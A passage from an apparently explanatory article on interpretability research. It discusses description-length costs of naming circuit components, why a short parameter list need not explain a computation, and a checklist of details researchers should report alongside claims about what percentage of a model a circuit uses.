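where the second term is the number of bits needed to record the correct answers with the help of the circuit's predictions. In a model with 10,000 nodes, naming one more node costs about 13 bits. If that node lowers the cross-entropy by 0.01, it saves 0.014 bits per example, so it is worth including once there are more than about 920 examples. The researcher no longer has to pick a threshold, but the answer now depends on the number of examples.

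A deeper, unsolved problem is that a short list of parameters is not necessarily a short description of what they compute. Identifying the critical weight in Mistral-7B takes 33 bits, but knowing which weight it is doesn't explain how it affects the output. In the toy networks, listing the smallest sufficient set takes about 78 bits for the single path and 995 for the majority vote. Yet one sentence completely describes the majority-vote network: every weight has one vote, and the answer needs more than half of the votes.

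A useful account of a computation uses terms that people understand, such as "detects an opening quotation mark", and there is no agreed way to count the bits in such a phrase. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that interpretability requires descriptions of minimum length, but they also ask "of what kind of description?"

### What to state beside a percentage

A reader can interpret a percentage only if the researchers also state:

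- what they counted and what total they divided by, including any parts of the model they left out of the total;
- whether the figure covers one token, one prompt, one task or text in general;
- what they put in place of the removed parts, and whether they trained or rescaled the ones they kept;
- the loss with only the chosen parts, with the full model and with everything removed, ideally as a curve over several sizes;
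- what happens when they remove the chosen parts and keep the rest.
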